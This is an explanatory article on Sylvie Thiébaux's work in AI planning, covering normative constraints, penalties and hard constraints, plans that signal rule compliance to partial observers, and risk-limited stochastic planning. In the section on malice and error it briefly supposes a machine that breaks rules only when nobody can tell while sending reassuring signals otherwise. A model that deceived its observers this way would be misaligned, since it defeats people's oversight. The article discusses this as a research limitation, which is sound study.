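# Sylvie Thiébaux's research on ethical and normative constraints in AI planning

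## What is ethical planning, and what part has Thiébaux had in it?

In *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021) argue that a machine should act only in ways permitted by the moral and other rules that apply to it, and that it should choose actions people can recognise as permitted.

Their paper belongs to ethical planning, a small area that combines moral philosophy with automated planning. Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds planners, which are programs that work out what to do given a model of the available actions, a starting state and a goal. In ethical planning, the program also receives normative constraints, which are moral, legal or social rules written so that a planner can check whether a plan obeys them. Sylvie Thiébaux, the paper's third author, is a computer scientist in Canberra and Toulouse who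 has worked on planning for more than thirty years, mostly on questions not directly related to ethics.

### How a planner works

Suppose a truck must carry a package from a depot, D, to a customer at T and then drive home. Grastien and colleagues use a similar truck as their example. Suppose also that two routes join D and T, a short one through district C and a longer one through B.

A state is the model's description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the positions of the truck and the package. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the truck can perform it, and effects, which change the state. To drive from D to C, the truck must be at D; afterwards it is at C and no longer at D. To unload at T, the truck must be at T with the package on board; afterwards the package is at T. Each action also has a cost, which might stand for fuel or time. In this example,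 each of the two roads on the short route costs 2, each of the two on the long route costs 3, and loading and unloading cost 0.

The goal is any state with the package at T and the truck back at D. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The lowest-cost plan is to load the package, drive through C to T, unload, and return through C, which has a cost of 8.

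A person can find that plan at a glance, but the number of states grows very quickly. With twenty places and ten packages, each at any place or in the truck, there are more than 300 trillion states. Much research on planning, including much of Thiébaux's, therefore concerns search, which means finding a good plan while examining only a tiny fraction of the states. Planners commonly use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a given state is from the goal, to decide which states to examine first.

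The truck example is also unusually simple, because every action does exactly what the model predicts. If a road may turn out to be blocked, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough and the planner needs a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024), a primer that Thiébaux co-wrote, starts from the simple case and extends it to time and uncertainty through the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an action can lead to several states, each with a known probability.

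### Constraints and penalties

A rule might forbid the truck from passing through C with the package on board, perhaps because the package holds a dangerous chemical and C is full of houses. A planner can check this rule because the state records where the truck and the package are. If the model left out the package's position, no one could write the rule.

There are two common ways to make the planner account for the rule. A hard constraint removes every plan that breaks the rule, however low its cost, and the planner looks for the lowest-cost remaining plan. A penalty keeps all the plans but adds a cost to those that break the rule. The difference shows up when circumstances change. The last column below assumes that roadworks on the B route raise the cost of each of its two roads from 3 to 5.

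| Route out, route back | Obeys the rule? | Cost | Cost with a penalty of 3 | Cost with the penalty and roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | No | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| B, C | Yes | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| C, B | No | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| B, B | Yes | 12 | 12 | 20 |

On an ordinary day, both methods send the truck out through B and home, empty, through C, at a cost of 10. Once the roadworks begin, breaking the rule saves 6 and the penalty is still 3, so the planner with the penalty drives the package through C. The planner with the hard constraint still obeys the rule, at a cost of 14. The planner with the penalty breaks the rule because obeying it now costs more, even though nobody has changed the rule or decided that it matters less.

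A designer could raise the penalty. Any figure above 6 would work here, but in general the penalty must exceed the most that a violation could save, which the designer may not know in advance. If the B route closes, every plan that delivers the package breaks the rule, and a planner with a hard constraint reports that no plan exists. That is probably the right answer for a parcel of dangerous chemicals, but it may not be for urgently needed medicine, which a planner with a penalty would still deliver. A designer can also rank the two aims, so that the planner first minimises violations and only then compares costs. No saving can then justify an extra violation, and the planner still returns a plan when violations are unavoidable, though somebody has to decide that the delivery is worth the violation.

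*Planning in a normative system*, a paper from outside Thiébaux's group, covers both attitudes. Its agent may aim to comply fully with the norms, or may accept violations and account for the utility lost to sanctions. The paper expresses norms in two ways. Some norms concern actions in a given context, such as driving into C while loaded. Others concern whole sequences of states and are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "never" and "eventually". Some rules need the second kind. For example, checking whether a truck that entered a restricted area later reported it requires looking at the truck's whole journey.

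Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux define permissibility strictly, so a plan must obey every normative constraint, even if breaking one would make the plan more efficient. Their paper is distinctive in also requiring that the plan look permissible to an observer who sees only part of it.

### Thiébaux's career and research

Thiébaux took her doctorate at the University of Rennes in 1995. She worked at INRIA, the French computer science institute, and at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, before joining the Australian National University (ANU). Between 2003 and 2016 she also held various roles at NICTA, a national research organisation for information technology, including director of its Canberra laboratory of 150 staff and doctoral students. She lists her interests on her ANU homepage as automated planning, scheduling, diagnosis and search, along with their links to optimisation, machine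 learning and verification, and their uses in energy and transport.

She still holds posts in both countries. EurAI (2026), the European association for artificial intelligence, elected her a fellow this year and lists her as a research director (*directrice de recherche*) at the University of Toulouse. She is also a member of ANITI, the Toulouse institute for artificial intelligence. ANU's *From Melbourne to Dublin* (2026), a May article on the university's planning researchers, describes her as a professor there. Since 2019 she has been an editor-in-chief of *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's oldest journals, a post she shares with Michael Wooldridge of Oxford (Artificial Intelligence Journal, *Organization and Governance*).

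Her applied work gives a fair idea of what planning research is usually for. One project coordinated household solar panels and batteries on Bruny Island, Tasmania, so that they supported the local network and cut the use of diesel at peak times while still paying their owners. The US Air Force's research office funded another, from 2015 to 2018, on missions that must keep their risks below a set limit. That project produced methods for constrained stochastic shortest path problems, in which a planner seeks the way to a goal with the lowest expected cost, under limits on other expected costs. Neither project was about ethics, although a moral or legal rule might require a limit on risk.

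The largest recent project is TUPLES, short for "Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations". Thiébaux coordinated it from Toulouse. According to the University of Bologna, one of the partners, it ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with about €3.8 million from the European Union. The other partners included KU Leuven, Saarland University, Airbus and two smaller companies, Optit and SciSports.

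According to ANITI's *TUPLES* (2022), planners that reason from an explicit model are often too slow, and they adapt badly to situations the model leaves out. Systems that learn from data do better in both respects, but they are opaque and lack safety guarantees. The partners wanted to combine the two approaches and develop ways to verify and explain the results. They stressed that existing explanation methods dealt with isolated decisions, such as the label a network gives to one image. Plans are much harder to explain because each decision affects later ones. The partners' test cases included helping airline pilots, collecting waste and recruiting footballers.

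"Trustworthy" has a fairly narrow meaning here. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the aim in terms of transparency, robustness, safety and scale, and lists specialists in law and ethics among the participants. A waste-collection schedule could meet all of those standards without containing any moral rules. The work on verification is still useful to anyone who wants rules obeyed. If a planner searches through a model, a designer can make it reject any plan that breaks a rule. But a neural network that picks each action directly may not produce a complete plan to inspect beforehand, so someone has to show by other means that its choices, taken together, will follow the rules.

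Most of Thiébaux's recent papers are on learning for planning. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) represents planning problems as graphs, with points for objects, such as trucks and packages, and links for the relations between them. Because a graph can have any number of points, one learned model can handle problems of different sizes. Thiébaux gave a keynote on learning for planning at a 2025 knowledge representation conference in Melbourne. The same month, she, Chen and Trevizan taught the *ICAPS 2025 Tutorial on Learning for Generalised Planning*, on programs that solve families of related problems instead of one at a time.

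### Humanising Machine Intelligence

The 2021 paper came out of a different setting, a research project at ANU called Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI). ANU says it established the project in 2019, although UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023) gives the year as 2018. The philosopher Seth Lazar led it at the start. ANU funded it under its Grand Challenges scheme and, when it announced the launch, promised more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years. By 2023 the project had more than forty members and was directed by the computer scientist Lexing Xie, who had earlier written a paper with Thiébaux on neural networks for planning.

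Lazar argued for mixing the disciplines because people must first understand their own values and then represent them in a form that a computer can act on. The first task belongs mainly to philosophy and the social sciences, and the second mainly to computer science. In 2020, the project had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, along with nine research fellows. They had divided the work into four themes: the use of AI in government, personalisation, the interaction of people with AI, and "Algorithmic Ethics".

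The 2021 paper fits best under the theme of Algorithmic Ethics. Under this theme, the group asked whether there are general technical ways to build moral considerations into systems that can make morally significant changes in the world without an intervening human decision. The systems it was exploring included planning algorithms, robots, autonomous vehicles and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The group also listed many moral questions that it considered unanswered.

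Thiébaux contributed to HMI, a large joint project that other people directed. On their poster for the 2021 conference, Grastien and colleagues, including Thiébaux, all give "HMI, Australian National University" as their affiliation and state that the research is part of the project. Thiébaux also lists HMI among the research projects on her homepage.

### How much of her work concerns ethics

Very little of Thiébaux's work is explicitly about ethics. Her staff page at LAAS-CNRS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, lists sixteen conference papers from 2023 to 2025. Judging by their titles, none is about ethics. Ten are about learning, two about explaining policies, and four about search and scheduling. Her recent publications on ANU's research portal show the same pattern. The only explicitly ethical paper in these records is the 2021 one, a ten-page conference paper.

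It is also a joint paper, with Alban Grastien named first. The names are not in alphabetical order, which would put Claire Benn first, so Grastien probably did the largest share of the work, as first authors usually do in computer science. Grastien and Thiébaux were both in ANU's college of engineering and computer science, while Benn, a philosopher, was in another college. How the three divided the argument is not public, so it would be a mistake to credit Thiébaux alone with the paper's moral claims.

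Thiébaux's public remarks add little on this subject. In ANU's article of May 2026, she talks about the community around the main planning conference, whose forerunners she first attended as a master's student in 1992, and advises young researchers not to censor themselves. She does not discuss AI safety there, though she may well agree with the two colleagues who do. Charles Gretton, a former doctoral student of hers, calls for machines that deliberate "in a safe and trustworthy way", and the roboticist Rahul Shome contrasts planners, which can explain a choice, with less transparent language models. The paper she wrote with Grastien and Benn is the best evidence of her views on how a machine should treat moral rules.

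## How can a planner show an observer that it is following the rules?

An observer who sees only some of a machine's actions may be unable to tell whether it is obeying the rules, because those actions may fit both a permissible plan and a plan that breaks a rule. Grastien and colleagues call such actions morally ambiguous. They worry that people may stop trusting a machine that has done nothing wrong, or may interfere with it. For example, a dispatcher who suspects that a truck is taking chemicals through a residential district might order it to stop on a busy road, which would create a needless danger if the truck was on the permitted route.

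Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux call a plan acceptable if it avoids this ambiguity, so that whoever is watching can tell that it is permissible.

### The truck and its messages

As in the previous section, the truck in their example must take a package to T and return to D at the lowest possible cost, without carrying the package through C. From some places on other routes, such as location B1, it can send a message at a cost of 0.1. Each message records where the truck was, but not the time or the direction of travel. The observer receives the messages only after the truck has returned, in the order they were sent.

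The most efficient permissible plan is to carry the package to T through B1 and return empty through C. If the truck reports from B1, the observer learns only that it was there at some point. A truck that carried the package through C and returned through B1 could send the same message, so the observer can't tell the two trips apart.

The truck can't show that it obeyed the rule by announcing it, because a truck that had broken the rule could make the same announcement. In *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions*, a companion paper in a robotics journal, Benn and Grastien (2021) argue that a robot may have to demonstrate its ethical commitment through its behaviour. They propose a broad constraint, roughly that a robot should avoid even permissible behaviour if it could appear impermissible. The planning paper turns this idea into something a program can compute.

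### When is a plan acceptable?

Two plans match if they would give the observer the same observations in the same order. Let πp be the cheapest permissible plan, and let πi be the cheapest rule-breaking plan that matches it. Then πp is acceptable if

cost(πi) − cost(πp) ≥ δ

where δ is the cost threshold, the extra cost at which the observer dismisses the rule-breaking plan as an explanation.

The definition assumes that agents break rules to reduce the cost of their plans. A truck might cross C with the package because the road is shorter. If the only way to cross C and still produce the observed messages is a long detour, breaking the rule saves nothing, and Grastien and colleagues call such a plan irrational. The observer does not have to show that a violation was impossible, which would usually be too much to ask because a truck with enough fuel can produce almost any sequence of messages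 and still visit C.

The truck example from the previous section can illustrate this, using invented figures. The short route through C costs 4 each way, and the long route through B costs 6. In this version, B has a west gate, nearer the depot, and an east gate, nearer the customer. These divide the long route into three stretches that cost 2 each, from D to the west gate, from there to the east gate, and from the east gate to T. The truck can send one message each time it passes a gate, at a cost of 0.1 per message, and δ is 2.

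| Messages received | Cheapest permissible plan | Cost | Cheapest matching rule-breaking plan | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Out through B, back through C | 10 | Out and back through C | 8 | −2 |
| One, from either gate | Out through B, back through C | 10.1 | Out through C, back through B | 10.1 | 0 |
| West gate, then east gate | Out through B, back through C | 10.2 | Out through C, back through B, doubling back between the gates | 14.2 | 4 |

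The truck drives the same permissible route in every row, and only the messages differ. Sending no messages suggests a violation, because the most efficient trip without messages breaks the rule. A single message leaves the observer undecided. Reporting from the west gate and then the east gate convinces the observer, because a truck coming home through B reaches the east gate first and would have to double back to send the messages in that order.

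This clarity adds only 0.2 to the honest truck's cost. A truck that wanted to break the rule would have to replace its lowest-cost trip, at 8, with one that costs 14.2. The messages are believable because this increase of 6.2 is so much larger than the honest truck's. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) describe the same principle in signalling games, a branch of game theory, where a costly signal is reliable when a lower-quality sender often could not bear the cost of faking it.

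### Finding the cheapest acceptable plan

The cheapest permissible plan often fails the test, as the silent trip does here, so the planner has to look further. The algorithm that Grastien and colleagues give has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest permissible plan, πp.
2. Find the cheapest rule-breaking plan that matches it, πi.
3. If πi costs at least δ more than πp, return πp.
4. Otherwise, forbid the observation that πp produces and start again.

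With the figures above, the planner first finds the silent trip and rejects it, along with every other plan that sends no messages. It then rejects sending a single message from one gate, then from the other, and finally accepts the trip with two messages.

The first plan to pass is also the lowest-cost acceptable plan. Suppose that πp has just failed. Any other permissible plan with the same observation costs at least as much, because πp was the lowest-cost permissible plan available. It is also compared with the same rule-breaking plan, πi, because πi depends only on the observation. The difference in cost is therefore no larger than the one that was too small for πp, so the other plan fails too. This means that forbidding the observation removes no acceptable plans. Since the planner always takes the lowest-cost permissible plan left, it cannot reach a higher-cost acceptable plan before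 a lower-cost one.

Making compliance clear can also add much more to a plan's cost than two messages. Suppose that in three successive rounds the permissible plan costs 10, 11 and 12, while the matching rule-breaking plan costs 10, 12 and 15. With δ at 2, the planner rejects the first two permissible plans, because the differences in cost are only 0 and 1, and returns the third, where the difference is 3. The returned plan costs 2 more than the cheapest permissible plan.

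This guarantee holds only if both searches find the minimum. Many planners accept a suboptimal plan when finding an optimal one would take too long. If πp is suboptimal, the planner may waste some fuel. But if the planner misses the lowest-cost way to break the rule, it overestimates the difference and may return a plan that looks to an observer as if it breaks the rule.

### How hard is the problem?

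Grastien and colleagues proved that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Deciding whether any plan exists, without an observer, is already hard, but it needs memory that grows only polynomially. The observer adds difficulty that faster computers or better programming cannot remove in general.

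This is roughly because the planner must rule out many alternatives at once. It can find an ordinary plan by following one state at a time. But to judge whether an observation is incriminating, it must consider every state a rule-breaking truck could be in, given the messages so far, so it works with sets of states. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 states, and the number of possible sets of those states has 309 digits.

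Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, so a firm with a few routes might well get its answer quickly. But the proof does suggest that no method will work well on every large problem. The paper also reports on computation time, but Grastien and colleagues call their experimental results preliminary, so the algorithm's practical limits are still unknown.

### Revealing a goal and revealing compliance

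Other researchers had already worked on plans that are easy to interpret, mostly to help an observer recognise the machine's goal. MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues noted in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (2018) that much had been written about recognising an agent's goal, but less about helping an observer to recognise it. A plan that makes its goal easy to recognise is called legible. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) defines the most legible plan as the one that brings the observer's estimate of the goal as close as possible to the planner's actual goal. The definition also covers legibility after the first few steps, which matters to someone who has to react before the plan is complete.

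A legible plan can still leave an observer unsure whether it follows the rules. Everybody knows that the truck must deliver the package and come home. The permissible and forbidden trips share that goal, so an observer who is certain of the goal may still not know whether the package went through C.

Rani and colleagues also distinguish between showing a goal and showing what one means to avoid, and point out that the two can lead to very different routes. They note that existing methods for legibility assume the observer has a list of possible goals that includes the true one. A robot heading for a door may reveal its goal best by going straight there, even if that takes it past a safe full of valuables. An owner worried about theft would find a detour more reassuring.

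In the more general work on observer-aware planning, the planner tracks both the state of the world and the observer's beliefs, and can aim to make those beliefs accurate. Some recent models also let the machine send explicit messages. Even with a passive observer who sees everything, finding the best policy in one of these models is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as ordinary planning. The 2021 problem differs mainly in that the observer wants to know whether the machine has obeyed the rules.

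### What if the observer has a different picture?

The planner can predict the observer's conclusion only if it knows how the observer understands the situation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for machines that interact with people, distinguishes the model a robot uses to plan from a human's model of the robot. The two can differ about which actions are possible, what they cost, or where the robot started. Grastien and colleagues use a single cost function in their definition, so they in effect assume that the planner and the observer agree about costs.

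The planner can fail to convince the observer if they disagree even slightly about costs. Suppose the dispatcher believes that the drive between B's two gates has a cost of 0.5, when the true cost is 2. She will think that a truck coming home through B could easily have doubled back to send its messages in the innocent order. She calculates that the rule-breaking trip has a cost only 1 higher than the permissible one, a difference below the threshold. The planner uses the true costs, calculates a difference of 4, and predicts that she will be satisfied.

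The obvious fix is to run the test on the observer's model, but someone must first find out what that model is. If there are several observers, a plan that satisfies one may look suspicious to another.

### Malice and error

The assumption about motive is a more serious weakness, because it fits someone who cuts corners much better than someone who wants to do harm. A saboteur who wants the chemicals in C is not trying to save fuel, and would accept a cost of 14.2 for a trip that leaves an innocent-looking record. A broken navigation system may also send a truck through C, whatever the cost, on a trip that no sensible driver would choose. Raising δ does little about either case, because neither becomes less likely as the cost of the violation rises.

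Rani and colleagues model the observer's fear as a saboteur, an agent rewarded only for breaking rules, and calculate how useful each available action would be to it. They then propose two ways for a rule-following planner to distinguish itself from the saboteur. In "preemptive commitment", the planner tries to reach, as early as possible, a state from which it can no longer break the rules. For example, a cleaning robot might shut the door to the room where the valuables are. In "legible avoidance", the planner favours the actions that would be least useful to a saboteur, provided that it still does its own job well enough. The robot might move away from the room at once and take a longer route.

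They also tested the idea on thirty people, who watched simulated robots on a grid and had to protect a valuable item. The participants could stop the robot, and knew only that an unknown person with unknown intentions had deployed it. Each participant saw one robot that simply took the best route for its task, one that used preemptive commitment and one that used legible avoidance.

Legible avoidance reduced suspicion. On a seven-point scale of how much the robot seemed to be trying to harm the item, it averaged 1.40, against 2.40 for the best route. Preemptive commitment did not help, averaging 2.47. Eight of the thirty participants stopped the robot using preemptive commitment, compared with four for the best route and two for legible avoidance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped it because it first had to go nearer the valuable item.

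Ratings of overall trust did not differ significantly between the three robots. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and the stakes were low, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures. The results still give some reason to doubt that observers reason as a planner would. Shutting the door is about as good a proof of compliance as a robot can give, yet people reacted to the approach. This difficulty does not arise in the truck example, because the observer receives the messages only after the trip, but it would matter to anyone who used the 2021 method for a robot that people watch as it moves.

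Grastien and colleagues say that acceptable plans communicate a machine's understanding of the rules and its commitment to them. But one trip, however clear, is limited evidence of that commitment. The messages from B's two gates are good evidence that this package did not go through C. They are weaker evidence about the next package, because a machine that breaks rules only when nobody can tell would also send clear messages on the trips when it follows them.

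### Who sets the threshold?

The result depends heavily on the threshold δ. In the illustration with three pairs of plans, a threshold of 1 would let the planner return the plan that costs 11, while a threshold of 4 would rule out all three pairs. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one threshold over another.

δ can be thought of as a standard of evidence. Rani and colleagues assume an observer who expects agents to prefer better actions but to choose worse ones now and then. Suppose each extra unit of cost makes a plan three times less likely. A cost difference of 2 then makes the rule-breaking plan nine times less likely than the permissible one, and a difference of 4 makes it 81 times less likely. An observer who already distrusts the machine, or who has more to lose from a mistake, will need a larger difference to reach the same confidence. If many rule-breaking plans match the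 messages, their probabilities add up, so considering only the lowest-cost one overstates how likely the machine is to be following the rules.

Benn and Grastien apply their constraint to a series of examples and show how to modify it to account for preferences, probabilities and different attitudes to risk. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the basic test is too crude. Probabilities would also let a designer account for a known rate of faults, which a cost threshold leaves out. But a designer still has to decide how much risk of a wrong verdict is tolerable, and the detours may inconvenience people other than those who need the reassurance.

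The demand for clarity can also block a useful action. If the truck's radio fails, every trip is silent, and the cheapest silent trip is the forbidden one, so no acceptable plan exists, even though a permissible route is still open. On a literal reading of the 2021 paper, the truck should stay at the depot until someone repairs the radio, even if the package is urgent. Ranking the aims, as in the previous section, would help here too. The planner would never break the rule about C, but it would use the cheapest permissible plan if it found no acceptable one.

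## How can a planner obey rules about time and risk?

Thiébaux and her colleagues developed most of the methods in this section for missions with limits on risk, partly with US Air Force funding, and not as work on ethics. Applying them to moral or legal rules is an interpretation, though a natural one, because a duty to keep promises concerns what happens over time, and a duty not to endanger people can seldom require zero risk.

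### Rules about sequences of states

In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "in every state from now on" and F means "in this state or a later one". The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". The rule that the truck must never be at C with the package on board becomes

G ¬(atC ∧ package)

and the rule that it must eventually keep every promise becomes

G(promise → F kept)

A single state can break the rule about C, but the rule about promises can't be broken while the trip continues, because the truck might still keep its promise later. *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2018) treats the last state of a trip as if it lasted forever, so a promise still outstanding at the end counts as broken.

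The promise formula sets no deadline, and one state in which "kept" is true satisfies it for every promise made up to then. A designer who wants each promise kept separately must give each its own pair of facts, and can add a deadline by requiring the truck to act within, say, ten steps.

### Recording what a rule still requires

The truck's position and load do not reveal whether it owes anybody anything. The planner therefore adds to each state a record of what the rule still requires, and updates the record after every step. For the promise rule it looks like this:

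| What happens | What the rule requires of the rest of the trip |
|---|---|
| The truck leaves the depot | Keep any promise it makes |
| It promises a customer a second delivery | Keep this promise, and any later one |
| It drives on | Keep this promise, and any later one |
| It makes the second delivery | Keep any promise it makes |

The planner gets from one row to the next by rewriting the formula. "F kept" is equivalent to "kept ∨ X F kept", where ∨ means "or" and X means "in the next state". If "kept" is false now, "F kept" must be true in the next state, so the planner carries it forward. The record for the rule about C stays the same until the truck enters C with the package. It then becomes "false", because nothing the truck does afterwards can undo the violation. If the rule is a hard constraint, the planner can drop that branch of the search at once.

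The promise rule needs only two records (apart from "false"), so it at most roughly doubles the number of states. Other rules can add more. To check whether something was true exactly ten steps ago, the planner has to store ten yes-or-no facts, each of which can double the number of states.

Thiébaux had used this technique long before the work on risk. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) studied rewards that depend on the history of states, not just the present one. In one example, a care robot earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether handing over a pill is helpful or dangerous depends on when the patient last took one. Their software, NMRDPP, rewrites a temporal formula after each state to work out when a reward is due, and adds history to the states only as the search reaches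 them.

A reward of this kind works like the penalties described earlier, in that the planner will forgo it if earning it makes the rest of the plan too much worse. Someone who wants to keep a risk below a certain level therefore needs to set a limit that the planner can't trade away.

### Limits on expected costs

In a constrained stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), the planner minimises one expected cost and keeps each of the others within an upper limit. For example, a rescue drone might minimise the number of people it misses while limiting its expected flying time, its expected battery use and its chance of entering a dangerous area.

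The problem has a starting state s₀, a set of goal states, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The planner must minimise the cost C₀ while keeping the other costs, C₁ to Cₖ, within their limits, c₁ to cₖ.

Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, solve such problems with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Its unknowns are the occupation measures x(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. If unloading fails half the time and the truck keeps trying until it succeeds, the occupation measure for unloading is 2. Leaving aside dead ends, the states from which the truck can no longer reach a goal, the program is:

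- **Objective:** minimise Σ x(s, a) C₀(s, a), summing over all states and actions.
- **Flow conservation:** for every state s that is not a goal, Σₐ x(s, a) − Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) = 1 if s is s₀, and 0 otherwise.
- **Goal:** the total flow into the goal states is 1.
- **Limits:** Σ x(s, a) Cⱼ(s, a) ≤ cⱼ, for each j from 1 to k.
- **Sign:** x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Flow conservation means that the truck leaves each state as often as it enters it, counting its start at s₀ as one entry. The expected total cost is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by the expected number of times the truck takes it. The solution also gives the policy, in which the truck takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), the share of its expected actions in s that are a.

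In the more usual formulation, the unknowns are the expected remaining costs from each state. When there are several kinds of cost, a planner must also ensure that all these values come from the same policy. This requires multiplying unknowns together, which makes the problem intractable for all but the smallest cases.

### A limit of 5%

Suppose a truck can take a short route, which costs 4 and has a 10% chance of a breach, such as a leak near houses, or a long route, which costs 10 and has a 2% chance. The chance of a breach must not exceed 5%. If a breach counts as a secondary cost of 1, its expected value is the same as its probability. Let p be the occupation measure for taking the short route from the depot. By flow conservation, the figure for the long route is 1 − p, and the planner has to

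minimise 4p + 10(1 − p), subject to 0.1p + 0.02(1 − p) ≤ 0.05.

The constraint simplifies to p ≤ 0.375. The short route has the lower cost, so the planner takes it with the highest probability allowed, p = 0.375. The expected cost is 0.375 × 4 + 0.625 × 10 = 7.75.

The optimal policy therefore chooses a route at random, taking the short one on about three trips in eight. An ordinary SSP always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness, but an SSP with a limit may not.

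A penalty would not reliably produce this mixture. If the penalty for each breach is below 75, the planner always takes the short route, and if it is above 75, the planner always takes the long one. At exactly 75 the two routes tie. Whoever sets the limit can also see from this figure that each extra percentage point of permitted risk, up to 10%, would save 0.75 per trip.

### Searching without building every state

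A linear program over all the states is out of the question for most planning problems, because there are far too many. The algorithm of Trevizan and colleagues, called i-dual, builds the program piece by piece:

1. Start with the starting state alone.
2. Treat the states at the edge of the explored region as temporary goals, and charge the truck an estimate of each cost still to come for stopping there.
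3. Solve the linear program for this smaller problem.
4. Expand only the edge states that the current best policy might reach, and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when the policy no longer reaches any temporary goal.

If the estimates never exceed the true costs, the result is optimal. Otherwise, i-dual may return a suboptimal policy or fail to find one that exists, but any policy it returns still respects the limits. This suits rule enforcement, where staying within the limits matters more than minimizing cost.

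Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full linear program, allowing each 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. In one set of problems, a robot had to stack blocks that might explode, with a limit on the expected number of explosions. On a problem with five blocks and a limit of 0.10, i-dual took 9.7 seconds on average and examined about 3,500 states, compared with 849 seconds and 343,000 states for the full program. The full program solved no problems with more than five blocks, but i-dual solved some with eight.

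The gain varied considerably. On another five-block problem, with a limit of 0.07, i-dual was only about twice as fast as the full program on the runs that each completed. The full program often did better on a set of lift problems in which every passenger had separate limits on expected waiting and travel time. In one group of 30 problems with two lifts, the full program solved all 30, while i-dual solved at most 16 with estimates that guarantee an optimal policy. With estimates that don't guarantee one, i-dual solved all 30 in an average of 9 seconds, compared with 375 for the full program.

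Of these tests, the lift problems come closest to a moral rule. Each passenger has their own limits, so the planner cannot give one person an excessive expected wait to save time for everyone else.

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) introduced CARL, an algorithm that solves a series of problems without limits instead of a series of ever larger problems with limits.

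### Temporal rules with probabilities

The limits in i-dual apply to sums of costs. In their 2018 paper, Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan extended the approach to LTL rules, each of which must hold with a probability in a given range. A designer could ask for the lowest-cost policy that reaches the goal, keeps the package out of C with probability at least 0.95, and keeps all the truck's promises with probability at least 0.99.

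The planner pairs each state with its records for all the rules. The probability that a policy satisfies a rule is the share of the flow that arrives at goal states whose records show the rule satisfied. Each rule therefore becomes one more linear constraint, and the planner can solve the whole problem with the same kind of search. The three researchers also added an estimate of the best remaining chance of satisfying each rule, which lets the search abandon branches early when that chance is too low.

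Their main competitor was Prism, a leading program for checking probabilistic systems. Prism first translates each rule into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of states, and then combines it with the entire model. The automaton has to be deterministic, which can make it enormous. For one rule about the order in which a factory starts its machines, Prism's automaton had 29,979 states, while the looser kind that the new method can use had 13.

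One test involved two robots, Wall-e and Eve, in a corridor lined with rooms. They had to meet with probability at least 0.5 and, once together, stay together for certain. Wall-e also had to avoid visiting any room twice, except possibly the last, with probability at least 0.8. Baumgartner and colleagues found that their methods outperformed Prism on both this test and the factory one. The problems were small, though, with at most seven rooms or eight machines, and the extra estimate was worth computing only when a rule's automaton was fairly small.

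The paper also contained a theorem that the new method needs much less time in the worst case than general-purpose checkers. Baumgartner and colleagues have since reported in a correction that this theorem is wrong and that a correct version of the algorithm has a higher complexity. The error does not affect their proofs that the method finds an optimal policy whenever a suitable policy exists, or their experiments, which used a correct version.

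### Should a truck use up its permitted risk?

An optimiser uses the full 5% risk allowance whenever doing so lowers the cost, although the official who set the limit may expect a careful operator to stay well below it. Always taking the long route would lead to about 20 breaches in a thousand trips, while the optimal policy leads to 50 and saves 2.25 per trip. The policy also leaves no margin for error. If the real chance of a breach on the short route is 12%, the overall risk is 5.75%, which is above the limit.

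A designer can lower the limit, or combine it with a penalty so that even permitted risk counts against a plan. With a penalty of 80 per breach, the truck in the example always takes the long route.

A separate objection to randomness is that two identical deliveries on the same morning may go by different routes only because of a random draw. A safer route is open on every trip, so the draw can't be defended as a fair way to share an unavoidable burden. And once the short route is drawn, the chance of a breach is 10%, twice the limit. The policy complies only when the risk is averaged over the possible routes before the draw.

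A stricter rule could cover the risk that remains after the draw. In an earlier paper, *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017), Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan worked with PCTL\*, a language in which one statement about probability can contain another. Their example is that, with probability at least 0.8, whenever the temperature exceeds 30° there is at least a 0.5 chance that it will eventually stay below 24°. For the truck, a designer could write

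P≥1 X (P≤0.05 F breach)

which means that after the first step, whatever it was, the chance of a breach must still be at most 5%. If the first step puts the truck on its chosen road, this rules out the short route.

Planning under such rules is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The three researchers made the problem solvable by fixing in advance how much a policy may remember, such as the last ten states. Their method breaks the formula into parts while stepping through the model, and produces a system of equations and inequalities whose solutions are the policies that satisfy the formula. They proved that the method always finishes and gives correct answers, but they had not yet implemented it. The equations may also be nonlinear, which makes them much harder to solve than a linear program.

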